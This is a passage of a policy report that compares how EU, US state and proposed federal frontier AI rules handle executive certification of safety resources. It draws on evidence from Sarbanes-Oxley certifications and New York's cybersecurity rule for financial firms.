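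The European Union's main text on safety resources is its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Commitment 8 of that chapter covers responsibility for "systemic" risks, roughly the large-scale dangers that come with the most capable models. Under Measure 8.1, a developer must define who oversees these risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors their management, and who provides assurance that this is done properly. Measure 8.2 requires the company's management bodies, meaning its board and senior executives, to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to those people. It lists human, financial, and computational resources, and access to information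 and knowledge.

This is close to the list that a resourcing certification would need, although testing time is missing. The Code also supplies a kind of adequacy standard by defining "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, with reference to best practices, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go beyond it. An assessor could apply this fairly easily to a company that had promised an evaluation and then lacked the chips to run it. It would be much harder to apply to a company with a modest plan and just enough staff to carry it out, because the assessor would have to compare that company with others, and developers publish few comparable figures on safety staff or compute. Comparison would also fail to reveal any kind of work that every developer underfunded.

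No executive has to sign a statement that the resources are appropriate. The management bodies are collectively responsible for overseeing them, and a board could probably meet this duty by discussing the safety budget once a year and recording the discussion in its minutes.

The European Commission has been able to enforce this part of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving misleading answers to its requests. The Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Underfunding a safety team does not in itself break the Act, and would matter mainly as evidence that the company had not done the required work. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, so it is too early to know how strictly it will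 interpret "appropriate".

### Three state laws

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed a different bill from Wiener, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models. The framework must describe the internal governance that will ensure the company follows it. The law does not specify who must be in charge or what resources they should have, and it does not require anyone to sign. It requires no independent audit, and the maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first offence involving a model that cost $1 billion to train.

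SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company might break this rule if it claimed to have a well-resourced safety team while knowing that the team could not finish its evaluations. Saying nothing about resources would not break the rule, so a cautious lawyer would advise silence. A certification requirement would rule out silence by making executives state whether safety work is adequately resourced.

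The law also gives executives some of the information they would gather before certifying. Large developers must provide a channel for employees to report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. A safety researcher could report, for example, that the company had skipped planned tests for lack of staff. The channel works only if someone reports the problem, whereas an executive who had to sign a certification would have a reason to ask even if nobody did.

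New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act's most distinctive feature is a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already requires banks and insurers to certify their cybersecurity compliance every year. The office's staff will therefore have colleagues who know how such a system works. It is unclear whether the Act lets them require a certification from AI companies by regulation or whether the legislature would have to add one.

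Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which adds independent auditors who must assess a company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". SB 1047 used the same words in its audit provisions, just above the perjury clause. Laws since 2024 have omitted the executive's oath, but SB 315 still requires an outsider to check whether safety managers have real power.

"Empowerment" is probably the closest that American frontier AI law comes to a test of resources. An auditor could reasonably ask whether the head of safety can hire, whether anyone can overrule a decision to delay a release, and what happened to the team's last request for compute. An auditor could also check only that the organisation chart makes a vice-president responsible for the framework. The word permits either approach, so the rigour of the test will depend largely on how auditors interpret it and what companies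 will pay them to do.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal uses the same phrase. In June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released a broad discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced a bill based on it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which focuses on catastrophic risk from the most capable models.

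The bill has two main levels of duty. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish a safety framework and pay an independent auditor to check every year whether the company has followed the framework. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls, including how it designates and empowers senior staff, and the lead auditor signs to certify the results. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months on whether the company's framework, governance and risk controls are adequate. The organisation's lead partner certifies that the report is accurate and omits nothing important, and that the organisation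 is qualified, has no conflicts of interest and followed the rules.

No executive of the developer signs any of these documents. The bill requires the company to name only three of its people to the government, all as points of contact, and the main contact's job is to receive inquiries.

An executive's signature would fit most naturally on the company's reply to its verifier. After receiving an assessment, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommended corrections. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the assessment, the developer sends the Commerce Department a report that includes the main findings and the verifier's opinion. A material misrepresentation or omission in that report can cost the company up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues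 counts as a new one. Federal law also makes it a crime for anyone to knowingly lie to a government agency. But when many people have contributed to a report, it can be difficult to establish who made a false statement and what that person knew, and a signature would at least settle the first question.

The FRONTIER Act also contains a test of adequacy, which the state laws lack. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a poor test of safety resources because it compares total benefits with total risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If another $100 million of safety work would halve the chance of catastrophe, it would prevent $5 billion of expected loss, fifty times its cost,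 but the company could refuse to pay for it and still pass. A reasonable care standard, like the one in the final version of SB 1047, would be more likely to count the refusal against the company, because the test is whether a sensible developer would have taken the extra precaution.

A verifier could still decide that a thinly staffed safety team was a "material weakness" in the company's controls and recommend adding staff. The bill itself sets no penalty for a developer that does little about such advice, but it requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Until those rules existed, the main pressure would be publicity, since the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment.

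Individuals can face prison under one part of the bill. If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce can order the company to suspend or restrict it. Anyone who wilfully violates such an order, or directs someone else to, faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This would cover a chief executive who told staff to ignore the order, but not one whose budget decisions a year earlier had left the company unable to detect the danger.

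The executives who decide the safety budget do not have to sign, and the bill gives the verifiers, who do sign, considerable protection from liability. After a catastrophe, people who suffer losses can sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill forbids verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting anything important, but the penalties in the same section apply to developers. A dishonest verifier would risk its licence and perhaps prosecution under the general law on false statements. Some protection is probably necessary, since few organisations would accept the job if one disaster could bankrupt them.

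The table compares all these rules, with SB 1047 as it stood before and after the August amendments.

| Rule | Are safety resources named? | Is a responsible officer named? | Does an executive sign? | Outside check | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, July 2024 | No | Technology chief or above | Yes, under penalty of perjury | Yearly audit from 2028 | Prison for perjury; company fine of 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
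| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | No | Technology chief or above | Yes, without the perjury clause | Yearly audit | Company fine, only after harm or imminent risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes: staff, money, information and compute | Roles, which the company assigns | No | Commission can demand documents and test models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| SB 53 (California) | No | No | No | No audit required | Up to $1 million per violation |
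| RAISE Act (New York) | No | No | No | State oversight office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | No | Auditors assess the power of senior staff | No | Independent audit | Civil penalties |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | No | Auditors assess the power of senior staff | No, only auditors and verifiers | Yearly audit; licensed verifier for the largest companies | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

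None of the rules both names resources and requires an executive's signature. The closest thing to a ready-made resourcing certification would be the wording of the EU's Measure 8.2 combined with SB 1047's signature requirement.

### Where Congress stood at the end of 2026

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's record of the bill, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and it was still before them in September.

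If the bill passed in its current form, it would probably prevent states from adopting their own resourcing certification. According to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill overrides state law on the governance functions it takes over, including disclosure, to a state or to the public, of the practices a developer uses to manage catastrophic risk. A signed statement to a New York regulator that a company's safety resources are adequate would almost certainly count as such a disclosure. A state law that required a minimum level of safety spending, but no reporting, might survive, because the bill's list of functions covers disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting but not spending. However, the state would have no obvious way to check that companies obeyed such a law.

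The bill does leave room for federal rules on resources. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days from its passage to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, including the internal governance that ensures a company carries them out. The Under Secretary could plausibly require each framework to state the staff and compute it needs, which would give the yearly auditor a figure to check, but a later Under Secretary could remove that requirement just as easily.

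The certification that Anthropic proposed in June covers compliance with safety frameworks rather than resources. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft requires outside evaluators but sets no licensing requirements or standards for them and lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override the three state laws, and it would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security and the risks of automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language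 on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it.

A rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, may leave the states more freedom. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists provisions for safety frameworks, incident reporting, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but does not mention certification by executives. Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", which would leave California or New York free to add a certification of their own. The sponsors have yet to publish the bill's text, and Beyer says they are still seeking expert advice on it. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to be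 reintroduced in the next one.

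## Sarbanes-Oxley and the certification of company accounts

American chief executives and finance chiefs have certified their companies' accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act since August 2002. Congress passed the Act that July, after the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in accounting frauds. Their former leaders later said they had known nothing about the frauds. Researchers have studied the certifications for more than two decades and found that they exposed some problems. But most companies whose financial controls turned out to be failing had reported that the controls worked, and companies that had admitted weaknesses tended to suffer more than others when their accounts proved wrong.

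### What the two executives sign

Section 302 of the Act, now part of the U.S. Code, covers companies that file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares to the public. With each quarterly and annual report, the chief executive and the finance chief certify that:

1. they have reviewed the report;
2. based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no omission that makes it misleading ("material" means, roughly, important to a reasonable investor);
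3. based on their knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects;
4. they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that material information reaches them, have recently evaluated them, and have reported what they concluded;
5. they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls;
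6. the report says whether the controls have changed significantly since the evaluation.

In the Sarbanes-Oxley certification, "based on my knowledge" qualifies only the statements about the report's accuracy. The other statements mostly describe what the executives themselves did, so an executive who never evaluated the controls can't defend signing by saying that nobody had mentioned a problem. SB 1047 would have had much the same effect by requiring the officer to explain how they had verified compliance.

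Following the accounting rules isn't always enough to make the certification true. The law firm Dorsey (2002) quoted the SEC's view that "fair presentation" includes choosing appropriate accounting policies and adding whatever else investors need for a materially complete picture. Deciding whether a presentation is fair takes judgement, as deciding whether resources are "adequate" would in a resourcing certification, but auditors and courts had decades of practice at it. Simpson Thacher's *SEC Adopts New CEO/CFO Certification Rules Pursuant to Section 302* (2002) explains that the SEC's final rules also required companies to maintain "disclosure controls and procedures", the systems that get information, including information beyond the accounts, to the people who decide what to report.

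Section 906 requires the same two people to sign a separate statement, the one that carries criminal penalties. Under 18 U.S.C. § 1350, an executive who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the section's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. If the executive does so "willfully", the maximum is 20 years and $5 million. The statement has no "based on my knowledge" qualifier, but the penalties apply only to executives who knew of the failure, so signing carelessly is not a crime under this section.

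The Act barely addresses what happens when an executive cannot honestly sign. Faegre Baker Daniels (2002), another law firm, noted that it neither expressly allows an officer to withhold the certification nor sets a criminal penalty for doing so, though investors would probably react badly. The SEC prescribes the certification's wording, so executives cannot add qualifications to it. Instead, the company can disclose in its report a "material weakness", meaning a flaw in its controls serious enough to let a material error through. Its executives can then truthfully certify the report containing that disclosure.

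Section 404(a) requires management to assess the company's controls in writing every year, and section 404(b) requires an outside accounting firm to check that assessment, as Cunningham (2025) explains in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, written testimony to a House subcommittee. Large companies began filing these reports in late 2004. Most public companies are now exempt from the outside check, mainly because of their size.

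| Provision | Who makes the statement | What it covers | How often | Main risk for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 302 | Chief executive and finance chief | The report, and their own work on controls | Every quarter | Civil action by the SEC |
| Section 906 | Chief executive and finance chief | The report's legal compliance and fair presentation | Every quarter | Prison and fines, if they knew |
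| Section 404(a) | Management | Whether financial controls work | Every year | Civil action by the SEC |
| Section 404(b) | Outside auditor | Whether financial controls work | Every year, at larger companies | Discipline by regulators |

### Chains of supporting certifications

The chief executive of a large multinational can't personally check the stock count at every warehouse, so many companies responded to section 302 by asking subordinates to sign supporting certifications first. The Act doesn't require these, but it makes the two executives responsible for getting material information from the people below them, and a signed form is an obvious way to show that they asked for it.

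In a typical chain, the head and the controller of each business unit sign a statement a week or two before the report is due. They confirm that their figures are complete, that they know of no fraud, and that they have listed any exceptions. Regional finance heads rely on those statements when they sign, and the heads of tax, legal affairs and information technology sign for their own areas. A disclosure committee, which the SEC recommended in 2002 but did not require, reviews the exceptions and decides which belong in the report, and the chief executive and finance chief sign last.

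The useful part of these forms is the exceptions that managers report. If a unit head writes that a customer is disputing a $40 million invoice, someone at headquarters has to decide what to do about it. If 150 managers return forms with no exceptions for eight quarters in a row, the company may have excellent controls, or the managers may be copying last quarter's answers. The forms look the same in both cases, so a finance chief would have to visit a few units to find out which is true.

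Sections 302 and 906 don't apply to these subordinates. A manager who signs a false internal form could be fired, and the SEC can pursue people who falsify company records or mislead auditors, but the form is mainly a matter between employer and employee. The form also creates a record of who told the chief executive what, which can incriminate or protect the chief executive.

### HealthSouth and the problem of proof

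Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Act. He had founded HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama. Prosecutors said the company had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had run the fraud and hidden it from him. In June 2005 a jury acquitted him on all 36 counts, including false certification.

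Few cases are likely to have more insiders willing to testify about what a chief executive knew. But all of them had admitted to fraud and hoped for lighter sentences, so the defence could easily attack their credibility. Supporting certifications wouldn't have helped either, since the people who would have signed them were falsifying the accounts.

The signature did affect at least one person. Weston Smith, the finance chief in August 2002, has said that he at first refused to certify accounts he knew were false, then gave in. He left the post soon afterwards and went to the authorities in March 2003. It isn't possible to say how much of this was due to the signature, but Smith had tolerated the fraud for years before the law required him to sign.

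In 2009 an Alabama judge hearing a shareholders' civil lawsuit found Scrushy responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. The evidence was much the same as at the criminal trial, but the standard of proof was lower, and the judge only had to find it more likely than not that Scrushy knew about the fraud.

The main appeal ruling on civil liability is SEC v. Jensen, decided in August 2016 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Position on SOX 304 Clawbacks Adopted by Ninth Circuit*, Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve had been chief executive and finance chief of Basin Water, which restated its 2006 and 2007 accounts after both had left. A trial judge had ruled in their favour, but the appeals court sent the case back, holding that the SEC can sue executives who certify false reports as well as those who fail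 to certify. A commentary on JD Supra quotes the court's reasoning that executives may not sign "without a sufficient basis to believe that the certification is accurate".

That phrase comes close to imposing a duty to inquire, but the court did not decide what state of mind the SEC must prove. The majority cited an earlier decision from another circuit under which the SEC may not need to prove knowledge or recklessness. One judge wrote separately that the SEC should have to prove one or the other. An executive who signs in good faith after a weak check therefore can't be sure of avoiding liability, which probably gives executives more reason to ask questions than section 906 does.

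If misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts, section 304 makes the two executives repay the bonuses, share awards and profits from selling company shares that they received in the 12 months after it published the wrong figures. Jensen also strengthened this section, because the Ninth Circuit held that the misconduct need not be the executives' own. Section 304 reduces what executives can gain from a false certification, but they owe nothing until the company publicly restates its accounts. There is no equivalent of a restatement when a company turns out to have had too few safety staff.

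There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of cases that rested on a false certification alone. The best indication is *SOX 302 Certifications* (2020), in which lawyers reviewed five years of SEC enforcement and concluded that the SEC is reluctant to pursue a false certification unless it also finds fraud or a significant accounting irregularity. So prosecutors and the SEC mostly add a false-certification charge to cases they would have brought anyway.

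### What investors learned from sworn statements

On 27 June 2002, a month before the Act passed, the SEC ordered the chief executives and chief financial officers of 947 companies with revenue above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent accounts were accurate, or to explain under oath why they could not. The deadline for 688 of the companies was 14 August. The order turned out to be a useful experiment. If investors learned anything new from a sworn statement, the company's share price should have moved on the day it arrived, beyond the movement of the market, which economists call an abnormal return.

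*Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) studied the 688 companies and found no significant abnormal returns, whether or not a company certified, and no significant change in trading volume or price volatility. Haslem told Florida State University (2007) that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". More than 95% of the companies certified on time, and the rest were bankrupt or already known to have accounting problems, so the signatures did little to help investors tell companies apart.

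Banks may have been an exception. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, examined 40 of the 44 banking groups under the order, leaving out four that did little ordinary banking. All 40 certified, and on the day a bank did so its shares gained 0.2% to 0.3% on average, too little to distinguish from chance. But the first two banks to certify, on 31 July, gained more than 2%, and the shares of banks that had yet to certify rose on the same day. Hirtle attributes this to investors taking the first two certifications as a sign that the rest would follow. The sum of each bank's returns on 31 July and on its own certification day averaged 0.85% to 1%.

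The sample is small, and the result depends on attributing the gains of 31 July to two banks' filings. Hirtle checked this against the 25 next-largest banks, which did not have to certify, and found no significant gains on those dates. Analysts' forecasts of the certifying banks' earnings also varied less in the following year. The banks with more liquid assets and riskier loans, which are harder for outsiders to value, gained more. Sworn statements may therefore be valuable to investors when they can see little for themselves, and they would also see little of the safety work at an AI developer.

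Other studies of the same order disagree about whether the average company's shares had abnormal returns. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports positive abnormal returns for companies whose executives certified. Griffin and Lont concluded in *Taking the Oath* that the order changed how investors respond to financial reports, although Hirtle notes that they found more volatile prices and no abnormal returns. Zhang and Wiersema (2009) found larger gains where the chief executive owned more shares in the company or sat on other companies' boards, which suggests that investors gave more weight to some executives' certifications than to others'.

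Settling this disagreement would show only whether investors trusted the accounts more. A share price could rise because executives signed the certification, even if nothing changed inside the company. It could also stay flat if executives fixed their controls without investors noticing.

### Cautious accounts and cut budgets

Studies of company accounts come closer to measuring conduct. Most look at accruals, the entries that record income or costs before cash changes hands. Accruals involve judgement. If customers owe a company $100 million, and the company lowers the share it expects never to collect from 5% to 3%, its reported profit rises by $2 million, though it has no more cash than before. Researchers estimate a company's expected accruals from its sales and equipment, and treat the remainder, called discretionary accruals, as a sign that managers may be adjusting the figures.

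In a 2006 article in *Accounting Horizons*, Lobo and Zhou compared companies' reports from before and after the Act and the SEC's order. They found that discretionary accruals were lower afterwards and that companies recognised losses faster than gains. Both results suggest more cautious accounting, as one would expect from executives with a personal stake in not overstating profits. But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of certification from that of everything else that happened to American companies in 2002.

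Cohen, Dey and Lys studied a longer period, 1987 to 2005, in a 2008 article in *The Accounting Review*. Manipulation through accruals rose until 2002 and then fell significantly. Manipulation through real business decisions had been falling before the Act and rose after it. Such decisions included cutting research or advertising, and overproducing to lower the cost per unit. After 2002, companies that just met their earnings targets also relied less on accruals and more on real decisions than similar companies had before.

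The company in the example above could get the same $2 million by cancelling a research project. It would lose the research, but its accounts would be accurate and both executives could safely sign them. Managers were willing to make this kind of trade. In *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed senior finance executives and concluded that legally destroying shareholder value to hit earnings targets was pervasive, and cost more than the high-profile frauds of the time.

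Accruals would probably have fallen somewhat without the Act. Cohen and colleagues found that they were unusually high just before it, and accruals reverse over time because an estimate that raises this year's profit usually lowers a later year's. Reversal doesn't explain the rise in real manipulation, however, and the two changes together fit the idea that managers moved to methods that were harder to punish.

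Certification pushes executives to get the certified thing right, and they may do so by cutting something they don't have to certify. If they had to certify a developer's safety compute but not its testing time, testing time would be the obvious thing to cut.

### Who admitted that their controls were weak

Companies' reports on their own internal controls are the closest match to a statement about resources. From August 2002 until late 2004, section 302 required executives to evaluate these controls, but outside auditors did not yet have to report on them. Ge and McVay (2005) identified 261 companies that disclosed material weaknesses in that period. They found that poor controls usually resulted from too few resources for accounting work, such as too few staff for one person to make payments and another to check them. The requirement to report on controls therefore led executives to disclose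 staff shortages, although no rule mentioned staff.

The outside audits seem to have uncovered many more problems. By 2005, according to Cunningham, auditors were issuing about 480 adverse reports on controls, compared with Ge and McVay's 261 companies in more than two years. The comparison is rough because larger companies faced the audits first, while section 302 covered companies of all sizes. Some executives may also have looked harder because they knew auditors would check the controls.

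Even with audits, most control failures went unreported. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later corrected their accounts and could be shown to have had weak controls while the accounts were wrong. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness at the time. The others and their auditors had said the controls were effective. The share that reported a weakness fell over the years.

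Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they were larger, needed to raise outside capital, used one of the largest audit firms, or paid their auditors more for other services. They were more likely to report one if their auditors had put in more work, if they had recently changed auditors or managers, or if their finances were already poor. Frontier developers are large and need a great deal of outside capital, so this evidence suggests they would be less likely than most companies to report a weakness.

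A second study, Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), suggests why so few companies reported weak controls. It followed 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010. According to the American Accounting Association's summary, *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, 134 had reported weak controls beforehand and another 314 acknowledged them only when they restated. This means that about 30% of the 448 companies that admitted to weak controls gave a warning before restating.

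The companies that had given a warning fared worse after the restatement. They were about 6% more likely to face SEC action, 5% to 10% more likely to face a class-action lawsuit, 15% to 26% more likely to change their chief executive or finance chief, and 6% to 9% more likely to change their auditor. These differences remained after the researchers allowed for the size and length of the misstatement and for the market's reaction to it. Companies that had given no warning fared better even in cases with evidence of deliberate misreporting. The researchers' explanation is that executives who have reported a weakness can't plausibly say later that they didn't know about it.

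However, the study covers only companies that later restated their accounts. It excludes any company that admitted a weakness, hired more accountants and never had to restate, and such a company may have benefited greatly from the admission. Cunningham cites an early study of 733 companies that reported weaknesses, in which 59% had corrected them within a year and 30% were still reporting the same weakness three years later.

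Under Sarbanes-Oxley, admitting a shortfall could become evidence for the prosecution, which would make executives less willing to sign a qualified certification. In a 2017 release from the American Accounting Association, a researcher who co-wrote a study linking control weaknesses to later fraud said its findings should encourage regulators to penalise companies that fail to report weaknesses. Such penalties would partly offset executives' reluctance to admit a shortfall. The drafter of a certification rule could also protect signatories who admit a shortfall and then fix it.

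More recent figures are no better. Cunningham reports that the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, analysed material restatements from 2013 to 2022. Depending on the year, only 8% to 26% of the control reports filed before a restatement mentioned the problem that caused it, compared with 50% to 60% afterwards. Public companies disclosed 479 restatements in 2024, over 25% more than in 2020.

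Small companies are a partial exception. Among those exempt from the outside audit, 42.4% reported in 2014 that their controls were ineffective, although no auditor would have contradicted them if they had reported otherwise. Investors may expect a small company to be short of accountants, so admitting to ineffective controls may do it little harm.

### Separating the signature from the audit and the scandals

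Besides requiring executives to certify company accounts, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a new regulator for audit firms, limited the consulting they could sell to the companies they audited, strengthened audit committees, protected whistleblowers and lengthened prison sentences. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor and one of the five largest audit firms in the world, collapsed in the same year. These events gave executives reasons to be careful with the accounts whether or not they had to sign them. A simple comparison of the years before and after is therefore very weak evidence of the effect of certification.

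Researchers have often compared companies just above and just below the size at which the outside audit becomes compulsory. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore found that the two groups differed in how often they replaced their chief executives after a restatement, but not in how often they replaced their finance chiefs. Cunningham cites another study in which companies subject to the audit had lower discretionary accruals than exempt ones. These studies are better designed, but they measure the effect of the audit, not the effect of certification, because executives on both sides of the threshold sign the same certifications.

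*Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that companies whose executives voluntarily certified their accounts were less likely to inflate their earnings. But executives with honest accounts have less to fear from signing, so the study may show only that companies with honest accounts are more likely to volunteer. A compulsory signature would not help identify those companies, because every company's executives would have to sign.

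The period from August 2002 to late 2004 is probably the closest thing to a test of requiring a signature and an evaluation but no outside audit. The 261 companies in Ge and McVay's sample are evidence that these requirements brought some weaknesses to light. It is unknown how many of them would have kept quiet without section 302, since many disclosed their weaknesses at the height of public anger about accounting fraud.

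Cunningham thinks officers' certifications matter more than audits, and he wants regulators to give them more weight. He argues that audits have led companies to design controls that are easy to document and test rather than effective, and that certifications seem to work better because officers, not auditors, are usually the wrongdoers. It makes sense to aim a duty at the people most likely to break it. But the companies in Rice and Weber's study had both certifications and audits, and two thirds of them still reported that their weak controls were effective. If anything, greater effort by the auditors was associated with more honest reports, which seems to count against Cunningham's view.

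Cost was one of the main complaints about the Act. Cunningham puts the average company's recent compliance budget at about $1.6 million and 11,800 hours a year, which is a real burden for a small company. A developer that spends billions of dollars a quarter on chips could easily afford the money, but the hours might be a burden if they came from a safety team of a few dozen people.

### What the law covers at a listed AI developer

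Anthropic is now subject to these rules. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have been listed for years. The Act does not require executives to certify the accounts of a developer that stays private and has no public debt.

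Anthropic's chief executive and finance chief will probably sign their first certifications in early 2027, with the annual report for 2026. A newly listed company doesn't have to include either section 404 report until its second annual report, so under current rules the first outside audit of Anthropic's financial controls would come in early 2028.

A pending SEC proposal would delay that audit. Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026) explains that only "large accelerated filers" would still need one, and that the threshold for this group would rise from $700 million to $2 billion of publicly held shares. Anthropic would meet the size threshold, but Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Streamlined Filer Status Categories* adds that a company must also have been filing reports for at least 60 months, up from 12. Anthropic would not reach 60 months until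 late 2031, and its first compulsory audit of controls would come in early 2032. Its executives would still sign, but for about five years no outside auditor would have to check what they said about controls. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, estimates that about 1,600 companies would lose the audit requirement.

The certifications would cover some statements about safety, because Section 302 applies to the whole report, including its descriptions of the business and its risks. Suppose a company states in its annual report that it completes every planned evaluation before releasing a model, but the chief executive has read in a memo that the team dropped four of the twelve planned for the last release. If a reasonable investor would think the discrepancy important, the chief executive can't truthfully certify the report.

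Describing a known problem as a mere possibility can also mislead. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet over quarterly reports that did not update its warnings about security risks after it discovered a flaw in its Google+ social network. A developer would run a similar risk if it warned investors that its testing "may" miss dangers when it knew the testing had already missed some.

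Disclosure controls could cover a little more, because they concern whether information reaches executives. In 2021 the SEC penalised First American, a title insurer, after its security staff found a flaw that exposed customers' documents and failed to fix it for months. The senior executives who wrote the company's public statements about the flaw did not know about the earlier finding. The SEC didn't have to prove that anyone had lied. The same approach could apply to a developer whose safety staff raised warnings that never reached the people preparing its reports. First American's penalty was small, however, at less than $500,000.

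None of this requires an executive to say whether safety resources are adequate. A company can avoid most of the risk by saying little about its safety work, as it can under SB 53. Materiality is also judged by what matters to investors, so a shortage of testers that endangers the public but is unlikely to affect the share price may not count. Investors might even welcome a faster release. Listing on a stock exchange may also add to the pressure on safety budgets. Safety research brings in little revenue in the short term, and Cohen and colleagues' findings suggest that executives cut this kind of spending to meet earnings targets.

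A developer's accounts would show very little about whether its safety work is adequately resourced. Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on research and development, of which $1.2 billion goes to safety. If it halves the safety budget and gives the other $600 million to the team training its next model, the total is still $20 billion and the reported profit doesn't change. Accounting rules require the company to disclose the total but not how much of it went to safety. The chief executive and chief financial officer could both sign the certifications required by sections 302 and 906, and an auditor who checked every figure would find nothing wrong.

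## New York's yearly cybersecurity certification for financial firms

New York's cybersecurity rule for financial companies is a close legal precedent for a resourcing certification. The state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), which will also house New York's new office for frontier AI developers, issued the rule in 2017 as 23 NYCRR Part 500. Since November 2024, the board of a bank or insurer under the rule has had to confirm that management gives the cybersecurity programme sufficient resources. Every April, the chief executive and the head of cybersecurity sign a statement on whether the company complied with the whole rule. DFS has fined several companies over false certifications, mostly because they lacked a security control or hadn't reported a breach, and has hardly ever raised whether they spent enough.

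### The form of 2017

Part 500 applies to companies licensed by DFS, such as banks, insurers, mortgage lenders and money transmitters. Each must assess its cybersecurity risks, build a programme to deal with them, appoint a chief information security officer (CISO), and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Some requirements are very specific, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password and which many companies neglected. According to Privacy + Security Academy's *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024), Part 500 became the model for several later federal and state rules.

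The yearly filings began in February 2018. Either the board or a senior officer could certify, and Lewis Brisbois' *Cybersecurity* notes that the definition of a senior officer included people responsible for the security of information systems. As under SB 1047, the executive who set the budget therefore didn't have to sign. The signer stated that they had reviewed the necessary reports and opinions from staff and vendors, and that to the best of their knowledge the programme complied. As in the Sarbanes-Oxley certification, the "best of their knowledge" qualifier applied to the statement about compliance but not to the statement about the signer's own review.

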